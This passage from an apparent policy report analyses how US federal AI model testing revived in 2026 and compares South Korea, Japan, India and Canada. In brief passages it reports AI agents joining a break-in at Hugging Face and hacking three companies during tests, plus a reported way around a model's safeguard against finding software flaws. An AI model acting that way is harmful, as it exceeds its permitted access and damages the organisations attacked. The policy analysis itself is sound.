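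Researchers know more about the people who offer evidence than about the officials who receive it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) measures the evidence outsiders contribute to US federal AI policymaking and concludes that the regulators' side needs further study. An experiment could start with a decision many public bodies make, such as whether to require an independent test before buying a chatbot for patients.

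The researchers would have a little-known testing firm and a famous university each test the same chatbot, once in the country's own hospitals and once abroad. If the results were similar, the researchers could write four honest briefs that differed only in who had run the test and where. They would send each hospital one brief at random, under the same neutral letterhead, since the Spanish experiment suggests that the sender's politics matter. After 18 months, they would check which hospitals had written a test into their contracts.

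Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that 32% of hospitals would require a test anyway, the same share as the Brazilian towns that already sent reminder letters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points, the researchers would need about 360 hospitals in each group, or 720 in all. They could use the same 720 to compare home with foreign tests and the firm with the university. To find out whether a local test and a famous tester strengthen each other, they would need roughly four times as many.

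No experiment of this size is possible for frontier models, because only a few governments make the decisions. Researchers could instead track what governments do with existing results. The joint exercise in ten languages included Malay, but Malaysia did not take part. If Malaysian officials use the Malay results as readily as the participating governments use theirs, how well a test fits a country probably matters more than whether its government helped run it. If they ignore the results, taking part may matter more, although they might have other reasons for ignoring them.

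## Why did the United States return to testing models before release?

The experiments on officials changed one influence at a time, whereas real governments face all of them at once. The United States still comes close to a before-and-after comparison because its policy changed under one president. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety. On 2 June 2026, he signed an order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Neither the president nor the party in power had changed, so something else must account for the shift.

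Six instruments make up most of the story, and only two of them ever bound a developer.

| Date | Instrument | What developers do under it | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden's Executive Order 14110 | Report safety test results for the largest models | Yes, until Trump revoked it |
| 2024 | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Give the US institute access to major new models before and after release | No |
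| 5 May 2026 | New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and revised ones with OpenAI and Anthropic | Give the institute early access for national security tests | No |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump's Executive Order 14409 | Offer models with advanced hacking abilities to the government for up to 30 days | No |
| 12 June 2026 | Export control directive to Anthropic | Cut off foreign nationals from two models | Yes, until the government withdrew it weeks later |
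| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Set up internal controls and hire an outside auditor | No |

### What survived the revocation

Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents emergency powers over industry, to make developers report the results of their own tests, but it did not let the government test the models itself. The government gained that access through the 2024 agreements that some developers signed with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the AI safety institute. The agreements did not provide for publishing results and did not include the other frontier companies, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators.

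Trump's revocation therefore removed a binding duty to report and left the voluntary testing in place. When Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, he presented this as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". Tom's Hardware reports that the institute's work hardly changed and that it went on testing whether models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. A month later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which made 103 recommendations for winning what it called a race for global dominance in AI, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The plan put CAISI in charge of evaluations related to national security.

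The administration had endorsed government testing nine months before Claude Mythos. It opposed rules that might slow companies down, and some of its officials doubted the danger. A draft executive order that leaked in late 2025 called AI's catastrophic potential a "purely speculative suspicion", according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay by a former White House staff member who contributed to the Action Plan.

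### Mythos and the order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that finished the British institute's simulated network attack. Nobody had used the model to cause a disaster, but the announcement showed what a commercial model could do. The government and Anthropic were in open conflict at the time. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. He had given up his shares in the company to take the post.

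CAISI announced its May agreements a day after reports that Mythos had led the administration to consider a compulsory review. All five major American developers were now taking part in voluntary testing. Under the agreements, CAISI can test models in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can join in through the TRAINS Taskforce. According to CAISI, the agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so a developer does not have to act on a bad result. The companies expect to benefit, and in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, says that testing builds trust and helps the company stay ahead of AI-driven cyberattacks.

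The executive order took longer. Politico published a draft on 22 May that asked for 90 days' access. Trump was due to sign it but postponed the ceremony after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) reported that he signed a milder version less than two weeks later. The signed order cut the 90 days to 30.

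The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text of the order. It works in four steps:

1. Security agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, sets the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
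3. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before a wider release.

Under the order, none of this may be read as authorizing a compulsory licence or permit. A developer that gives the government two days, or none, breaks no rule. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it, although CAISI tests for both. The order provides no new money, according to the Congressional Research Service.

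### Voluntary rules with an export ban behind them

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls covered even foreign nationals living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff, and the company switched both models off for everyone. This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguard that stops Fable 5 from finding software weaknesses. It complained that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow flaw, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

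The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the action against Anthropic, and at the end of June the department lifted the controls but reserved the right to reconsider (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The former staff member behind Hyperdimensional argued that these events had in effect turned a voluntary programme into a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the officials who ran it, and predicted that the government would refuse every request for a general release until it had a safety standard. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in late summer, so refusal did not become permanent. But developers deciding whether to volunteer a model now knew that the government could take one off the market within a day.

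CAISI's role meanwhile shrank. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing its assessments and to take down its May announcement, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The order upset some of their colleagues, who thought it gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role. In October a White House official said that three senior CAISI staff would move to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

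The administration finished its testing framework on 3 August but kept the details secret, including the measures and the starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The developers had received a draft a week earlier. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process for giving the government priority access to models.

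### The summer's incidents and the accord

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agent had taken part. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests that were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a partner.

These incidents may have changed the framework's unpublished content, but they cannot explain why it exists. The June order had already set a deadline of 1 August, and the Financial Times reported on 1 July that the White House was in "advanced talks" with developers, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

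Congress reacted more visibly. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing before release on the day of OpenAI's admission. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems and would let the government order them to use it. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, presents the act as a response to the attack.

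Pressure on the White House grew in September, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed a slower pace of development. Trump responded on 14 September by calling talk of AI destroying the world a "hoax" and asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 29 September he signed the accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

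The law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), describes a one-page accord with four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, for instance to prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor assesses both, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports. The signatories agreed only that it might make sense to turn these commitments into law "over time".

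On 3 December administration officials and the companies added dates. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by 31 January as well, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The announcement mentioned no penalty for missing a deadline. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, which creates the conflict of interest that Thurnherr and colleagues warned about. The auditor checks the company's controls rather than testing what its models can do.

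### The bills in Congress

Congress has not passed any proposal to make testing compulsory. The most developed, the Great American AI Act, began on 4 June as a 269-page draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would have established CAISI in law with $100 million a year, ten times its present allocation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The largest developers would have faced outside audits twice a year and penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, the draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

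Obernolte and Trahan then split the package. The safety rules became the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July (House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). No part of the package had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trahan rewrote the bill in November, and by early December Obernolte had not signed on to the new version.

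The table compares it with three other bills from November and December. The information on the American AI Security Act comes from the trade publication MeriTalk, and the rest comes mainly from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
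| Who tests | The NSA | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a release | The NSA, in effect, through its recommendations | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | A new Commerce Department regulator, which must approve each release | The Commerce Secretary |
| State laws | No override reported | Overrides only weaker ones | Leaves stronger ones in force | Leaves stronger ones in force |

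Under the American AI Security Act, a developer that submitted a model on 1 March would normally wait until the end of the month, or until the end of April if the NSA extended its review. It would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. A substantial change to the model would start the process again. The deadline would protect companies from an agency that stalls, but an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined.

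Josh Gottheimer, the bill's lead sponsor, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on private testers but leave the power to stop a release with the government. FRONTIER gives developers the most freedom, with no binding federal safety standards and a Commerce Secretary who could intervene only against what the July text called an "imminent catastrophic risk". MONITOR would require developers to get approval even when nobody had found a danger. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

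They consider SAFE the strongest, partly because it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require human oversight of AI systems that help build their successors. But most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, compulsory testing would begin in the summer of 2028.

In June, before the export directive, Anthropic also called for the government to have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks.

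### Parties and the November elections

Party loyalty explains the revocation well and probably explains the renaming, but it doesn't explain why testing survived the change of party. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) describes a sharp change of direction, from managing the risks of AI under Biden to removing obstacles to innovation under Trump. Yet Trump extended testing to three more companies once the subject was national security. Republicans in the administration seem to have objected to binding rules and to the word "safety" more than to government testing.

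Some House Republicans and Democrats also cooperate on AI safety. Republicans co-sponsor the American AI Security Act, the Kill Switch Act and the SAFE draft, and members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The sharpest disagreement has been over state laws. According to LawAI, a research group on AI law, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding them before Trahan agreed. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were still working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block models and would override state laws. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked the Senate to set minimum rules that states could exceed.

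After the elections, Trahan's new draft did what the advocates had asked. Democrats had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). With a House majority coming in January, Trahan needed fewer Republican votes, so the elections are the most likely reason the override shrank. The change of control cannot explain the return to testing, which came months earlier, although the approaching vote may have made the September accord more attractive to Trump.

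Voters gave Congress only a vague mandate on AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. That question does not separate model testing from electricity bills and local building projects, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. A compulsory testing law would still need Trump's signature, since Democrats are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. They also lack the 60 senators usually needed to end debate on a bill.

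### What the five explanations predict

Scientific authority does not seem to explain the return to testing, because neither expert opinion nor officials' willingness to listen to it appears to have changed beforehand. Researchers had been warning about dangerous capabilities since before the revocation. The United States had recently declined to back the International AI Safety Report, and the White House then dismissed a CAISI director with experience at two leading laboratories. An essay in Hyperdimensional, whose writer warned colleagues about these risks while working in the White House and regrets failing to persuade them, attributes the change to the progress of AI rather than to anyone's rhetoric. This is an insider's judgement from a writer who favours restraint in regulation, but it is consistent with the dates.

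The case better fits the idea that officials respond to tests that bear on their own decisions. The order concerns one danger, hacking, and gives the main judgement to an agency that already defends government networks. With the June directive, officials acted within days on a finding about one safeguard in one product. However, the best-known test of Mythos took place in Britain, on a simulated network with no particular connection to the United States. The government classified its own tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether the results persuaded anyone.

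Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts that a visible event will set off a burst of activity that draws on whatever solutions are ready. This happened twice. After Mythos, the government turned to CAISI's existing agreements within about a month. After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress introduced bills within a week. FRONTIER came out the same week, but most of it dates from the June draft, so the attack drew attention to it more than it shaped its content. Mythos had harmed nobody, so it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense and was closer to the worsening statistic in Kingdon's problem stream.

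If developers' consent decides how far testing goes, it should have gone exactly as far as the companies would accept. Industry objections did help to cut the review from 90 days to 30, and every instrument that still applies is voluntary. But Anthropic did not consent to the export directive, and in September the companies' leaders were asking for more regulation than Trump wanted, which suggests he did not simply give the industry what it asked for. They also seemed to agree on some of the details. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party audits. Congress had passed none of these measures by early December, so the companies' consent was not enough to produce a law.

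Existing laws and agencies explain how the government acted so quickly. CAISI had agreements it could extend, and the Commerce Department had export powers designed for sensitive technology. The Congressional Research Service also sees the June order as continuing the federal practice of relying on voluntary evaluations and agencies' existing authority. But continuity does not explain the choice of agency. It would have left CAISI in charge, but the order moved the central decision to the NSA and left NIST, CAISI's parent, with a consulting role. Several agencies could plausibly claim the job, and the security officials had more influence in the White House.

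### The demonstration, the disclosure or the institute

In the spring of 2026, a model showed a new level of hacking ability, its developer announced this publicly, and CAISI, a testing institute from the Biden years, was available to respond. CAISI's role is the easiest of the three to assess because the institute had been there throughout. It kept testing in 2025, but the White House did not consider compulsory review that year. Without CAISI, there would have been no agreements to extend in May, but the security agencies could still have designed the June order, which depends mainly on them. CAISI therefore explains the speed and form of the first response, but little of the decision to respond.

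The effects of the ability and its disclosure are harder to separate, because Anthropic was responsible for both. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities moved her to support a federal bill, so the disclosure had some influence. But officials had good reason to distrust Anthropic's word in April 2026, because they were in a public dispute with the company and it had a commercial interest in making its product sound powerful. Independent results from the British institute probably made the claim harder to dismiss.

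The administration's treatment of OpenAI is further evidence that the ability itself mattered. It asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 in June, weeks before OpenAI's own alarming disclosure. By then officials were restricting models that rivalled Mythos, whoever made them. If Anthropic had kept quiet, the government would probably have faced the same question within months over another developer's model, though perhaps after an attack instead of an announcement.

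## Do the explanations hold in South Korea, Japan, India and Canada?

So far each of the five explanations has rested on the country that suits it best, and the American reversal gave some support to nearly all of them. South Korea, Japan, India and Canada offer a fairer test because none of the explanations was based on them. South Korea and Japan have passed AI laws, India has relied on guidelines, and Canada's AI bill died in parliament. All four governments also announced an AI safety institute.

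### South Korea

In April 2024 South Korea's science ministry urged the National Assembly to pass a pending AI bill. Some participants at a ministry meeting argued that South Korea had its own AI companies and needed a different framework from the EU's, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations*. The government opened its AI safety institute that November. On 26 December the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which combines support for the industry with rules on trust and gives the institute a legal basis (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2024).

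The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called its safety duties for the most powerful systems a world first. Comparable EU duties, however, had applied since August 2025. Developers must identify, assess and reduce a system's risks and monitor it continuously. *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (윤, 2026) explains that these duties apply only to a system that was trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, uses state-of-the-art technology and threatens grave harm to basic rights. In September 2025 no model in the world met the computing threshold, according to The Asia Business Daily, though the government expected some to reach it soon. Draft rules would make developers report serious incidents within seven days, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

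A second set of duties covers "high-impact" AI in ten areas, including healthcare, hiring and lending. Companies decide for themselves whether they are covered and can ask the ministry if they are unsure. The ministry had received only about ten requests by September 2026, according to 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다* (2026). It hopes to publish clearer guidelines in January 2027.

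The government has put off enforcement for at least a year. During that time it will generally not investigate or fine anyone, except where AI causes serious social harm such as a death, according to the US International Trade Administration. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. South Korea has therefore reached the fourth degree of adoption, a legal requirement, but not the fifth. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports that the planned budget for 2027 includes more than 6 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion for safety and trust.

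Developers' consent explains the delay fairly well. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% said they were not ready to comply, and one legislator had proposed postponing the Act until 2029. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government offered the grace period instead. Existing law also shaped the Act. Under the draft decree, a company that meets its duties under certain older laws, such as the one on digital medical products, is treated as meeting its duties under the Act.

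Shocks explain less in South Korea. In 2024 a scandal broke over sexual deepfakes on Telegram, most of them of underage girls. Legislators made it a crime to view such images, and the AI Basic Act requires labels on AI-generated content. But the scandal was about fake images, so it gave people no particular reason to want evaluations of the most powerful models.

Legislators introduced nine amendments to the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, including one that would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). On 6 November the presidential AI committee adopted a framework that gives priority to amending the Act or other existing laws over passing new ones. According to OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련*, there have been 477 bills mentioning AI since the present Assembly opened in 2024.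 Of these, 15 concerned safety and trust, and 90 concerned the spread of AI through industry.

### Japan

Japan set up its AI safety institute in February 2024, a year before the Cabinet sent parliament a bill to promote AI. The resulting AI Promotion Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025. It lets the government plan and support research, ask companies for information, issue guidance and publicly name those that do not comply. It contains no fines or criminal penalties for private companies. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats Japan as proof that a measure can be a law without any power to compel.

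The Act does not require developers to test anything. The economy ministry gives practical advice in its *AI Guidelines for Business*, which reached version 1.2 in March 2026. Japan has a working institute that takes part in joint tests with other countries' institutes, so its degree of adoption is "funded and staffed".

The existing-agencies view fits best. Japanese ministries already guided companies through principles and sector guidance, and the Act gave that practice a statutory basis. The Act's purpose fits as well. The government's wider strategy presents AI as an answer to an ageing population and weak productivity, so the government wants companies to use more AI and has little reason to begin with penalties.

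The developers' view is hard to test, because the Act requires little that a company would want to refuse. No single accident explains the Act's timing. Scientific authority may have had more influence inside the institute, which planned from the start to adopt tests that others had developed. If so, foreign research reached Japan through the institute, though it has not led to a legal duty. Public naming might still persuade Japanese companies that value their relations with the ministries, but only a record of the government using the power could show this.

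### India

India has one of the strongest practical cases for local testing. Its constitution lists 22 languages, and the small Llama model that gave no unsafe replies in English gave some in Hindi and Bengali. In January 2025 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the information technology minister, announced plans for an AI safety institute, with an emphasis on Indian data and the country's social and linguistic diversity. Universities and other partners would do much of the work.

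The ministry published its voluntary AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They propose what Prabhakar and colleagues call a "light-touch architecture", along with a database of AI incidents. They also propose an AI safety institute, which the minister had announced ten months earlier. India therefore seems to be somewhere between endorsing an institute and having a working one. Spending on computing is easier to find. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's development programme, had brought more than 38,000 graphics processors onto its shared computing portal by March 2026.

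The only binding rules in the portfolio concern personal data. India issued them in November 2025 under its 2023 data protection law, and the main duties take effect in phases. They protect people whose data a company uses, but they do not require anyone to check whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers in Indian languages such as Tamil.

India fits poorly with the view that local testing persuades governments. Ministers acknowledged the clear need for tests in Indian languages, but no such test had become a requirement by mid-August 2026. Supporters of the view can answer that Indian officials had an argument for local testing but no local results yet. Singapore's officials, by contrast, watched pairs of companies finish 17 tests before they wrote their guidance. India had also endorsed the scientific consensus, through Vaishnaw's foreword to the International AI Safety Report. Neither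 the local argument nor the scientific consensus had yet produced a duty to test. On the existing-agencies view, the obstacle was that no Indian agency already had the job of testing AI.

### Canada

Canada proposed AI legislation early. In June 2022 the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. Anyone responsible for a "high-impact" system would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased output, and a new commissioner would have helped the minister enforce the rules. The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, and critics complained that the government had consulted few people before introducing it. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments that listed high-impact uses and added duties for general-purpose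 systems.

A Commons committee was still considering the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed the bill. The institute survived because its funding did not depend on AIDA. The government had launched it in November 2024 with the C$50 million promised that spring, and it has since taken part in joint tests. After the April 2025 election, Canada's first minister for AI, Evan Solomon, signalled that he would put adoption ahead of regulation.

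Canada is the hardest of the four cases for the scientific-authority view. Yoshua Bengio works in Montreal and urged legislators to pass AIDA quickly, and few governments have had such a respected scientist in their own country. His standing may have helped to secure money for the institute, but it did not get the bill through a slow committee and a minority parliament. Business leaders were divided over the bill, so industry opposition alone does not explain its failure. AIDA also required a new commissioner and new regulations before anyone could enforce it, so its failure fits the existing-agencies view.

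### Ten governments side by side

The table covers all the governments discussed so far except California, because it compares national governments. It includes the EU because EU laws bind member states directly. The Japanese and Indian rows describe the position in August 2026. The Canadian row stops in mid-2025, after AIDA had failed, and the other rows run to early December 2026.

| Government | Degree of adoption | Expert backing | Local testing | Shock | Developers' stance | Existing legal basis |
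|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Required by law; enforcement begun | Strong | Weak | After the law | Divided | Strong |
| China | Required by law, for content | Some | Some | None | Complied | Strong |
| South Korea | Required by law; enforcement deferred | Some | Some | Before, on another subject | Divided | Some |
| United States | Practised by agreement | Strong | Strong | Before | Accepted | Some |
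| United Kingdom | Practised by agreement | Strong | Strong | After the agreements | Accepted | Weak |
| Singapore | Practised by agreement, for applications | Weak | Strong | After the pilot | Accepted | Some |
| Australia | Funded and staffed; law promised | Some | Some | Before | Untested | Weak |
| Japan | Funded and staffed | Some | Some | None | Untested | Some |
| Canada | Funded and staffed; bill failed | Strong | Some | None | Divided | Weak |
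| India | Endorsed | Some | Weak | None | Untested | Weak |

**Degree of adoption** is the furthest a government has gone with any kind of AI safety test. China therefore ranks with the EU, even though China's compulsory tests mostly check whether content is lawful. Australia's plan of November 2026 does not count as law because no bill has gone to parliament. Japan and Canada stay at the second degree because the tests they have finished with other institutes relied on cooperation between governments, not on agreements with developers.

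**Expert backing** is strong where leading researchers publicly asked for the measure, helped to write it or went to work for the testing body. Canada qualifies because of Bengio's support, and the EU because independent experts drafted its Code of Practice. American researchers had warned of the dangers for years. Singapore's pilot drew on practitioners instead of leading researchers, and elsewhere experts were one group among many. The column doesn't record whether ministers listened, because rating backing as strong when the advice succeeded would make the outcome part of its own explanation.

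**Local testing** is rated strong where a state body had organised or finished tests of its own country's uses or threats before the country took its latest step. Britain, the United States and Singapore meet this standard. The EU is rated weak because it wrote its law before it had testers. India had announced plans. The other countries had joined a shared exercise, except China, which had research from a government-affiliated institute.

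**Shock** records whether a visible harm or an alarming demonstration came before the latest step. The American entry is debatable because Birkland's definition of a focusing event would exclude Claude Mythos, which would change the entry to "none". Incidents in 2026 affected the EU, Britain and Singapore too, but only after their main decisions.

**Developers' stance** is "untested" in Australia, Japan and India, where the government had not yet imposed any costly binding requirement. Chinese providers "complied" because they could not lawfully release their services otherwise, which does not mean they consented. American developers accepted testing after objections had shortened the review period. In the EU, some companies fought parts of the law that others found acceptable.

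**Existing legal basis** is rated strong only where an agency already had both the power and a procedure that it could extend to AI. The EU had product law and a Commission used to imposing fines, and China had an internet regulator and a filing system. South Korea, Singapore, Japan and the United States had agencies with some relevant powers or long practice in guiding companies. The rating for the United States is the most doubtful because of its export controls. If they counted as a full legal basis for testing, the United States would have strong powers but no testing law.

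### Matched comparisons

South Korea and Canada are the most similar pair of countries with different outcomes. Both are wealthy democracies with AI companies. Both governments launched a safety institute in November 2024 and had a bill on high-impact AI in parliament, and both were in political crisis that winter. South Korea's parliament impeached the president on 14 December and passed its bill, the AI Basic Act, on 26 December. Canada's bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), died in parliament on 6 January 2025.

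Expert backing cannot explain the different outcomes, since Canada had more of it. Shocks in the sense of AI accidents don't explain them either. Two other differences look more promising. South Korea's Assembly kept sitting through its crisis, whereas Canada's Parliament stopped sitting. The bills also differed in content. South Korean lawmakers say that 80–90% of their Act promotes the industry, so a member could vote for it as an economic measure, whereas AIDA consisted of duties and penalties and was tied to a contested privacy reform. Australia plans to combine its safety duties with economic rules in a similar way to South Korea. Kingdon's theory accounts for the difference in sittings, but none of the five explanations really covers the difference in the bills' content.

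South Korea and Japan are another close pair, and the table probably exaggerates the contrast between them. They differ by two degrees in legal form but by much less in practical pressure on developers. They are neighbours and American allies, and passed AI laws within about six months of each other. South Korea's law has binding safety duties and Japan's has none. Yet during 2026 a Korean developer that skipped its risk assessment would usually have faced neither an investigation nor a fine, and even the largest possible fine would be small for a big company. A developer in Japan risked being named in public.

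China and the EU are the best pair for comparing different countries with the same outcome. Their political systems, their developers' behaviour and the worries behind their laws all differ, but each has an agency with experience of enforcing something similar. South Korea complicates this because it adopted a legal duty with only a partial legal basis, though it has also put off enforcing that duty. A strong legal basis therefore looks more useful for making a duty work than for getting it passed into law.

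Expert backing is strong in the EU, the United States, Britain and Canada, but their outcomes range from a law with enforcement to a failed bill, so it explains very little of the difference between them. Britain, the United States and Singapore all have strong local testing programmes, and none has a national law requiring developers to take part. All three governments with binding rules had done less testing when they legislated.

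Britain's experience suggests that a successful voluntary programme can make a bill look less urgent, but this pattern does not mean that good testing prevents legislation. Part of the pattern follows from the definitions, because a government reaches "practised by agreement" by finishing tests. Strong local testing therefore partly measures the outcome it is supposed to explain. The link between expert backing and adoption does not have this flaw, but it is weaker.

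### Few cases, copied rules and hindsight

Ten governments are too few to test five explanations. If each factor were either present or absent, there would be 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and at least 22 would have no government. For example, no government in the table has both strong local testing and a strong legal basis, so the table cannot show their combined effect. Adding countries would help less than it seems, because their decisions are not independent.

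South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is an example of governments copying one another. The Asia Business Daily reports that it reflects a US national security memorandum. President Biden's order on AI safety had used the same figure, and California's SB 53 uses it too, while the EU's threshold is ten times lower. The shared figure does not necessarily mean that the three governments each made their own judgement about danger. Biden's order, which had popularised the figure, was revoked a year before the Korean rule took effect. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the think tank ITIF called for the Korean threshold rule to be amended.

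Governments also copy each other's delays. According to Lee, South Korea's government considered the EU's difficulties when it decided on a grace period. Companies then spread the example. Frederico Costa, who runs AI and data policy in the Asia-Pacific region for Amazon Web Services, said in October 2026 that he often cites South Korea to governments writing their own rules, because it spent the first year on guidance before enforcement (심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*). If another government now adopts a grace period, an observer might attribute the decision to its start-ups, South Korea's example or Amazon's advocacy.

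Countries that copy one another's policies are not independent cases. Statisticians call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889 about customs that societies might have borrowed from one another. It affects the safety institutes most, because Britain set up the first one, others followed within a year or so, and their staff run shared tests. Nearly every country in the table therefore has an institute, so we can learn little about a country from the fact that it has one.

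Hindsight also biases the choice of countries. Singapore, Australia and the rest were each chosen as the strongest case for one explanation, so every explanation was certain to have a success. Canada was included because its bill was known to have failed. Hindsight could also bias the coding, since anyone who knows that China acted quickly will find it easy to call its legal basis strong. It would be safer to set a cutoff date before the decision, have two people separately code each country from documents up to that date, and report how often they disagreed.

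### Attempts to score national AI policy

Several teams tried in 2026 to compare countries more systematically. Prabhakar and colleagues designed a scoring method for eight governments, all of them in the table above except Australia and Canada. An evaluator first lists every official instrument in force on a chosen date, so that the score does not rest only on a country's best document. The evaluator then marks each feature from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified) and cites the provision that supports the mark. If the documents do not settle an item, the evaluator marks it "not scorable" and excludes it from the average, so that a government does not lose points because its documents are hard to find.

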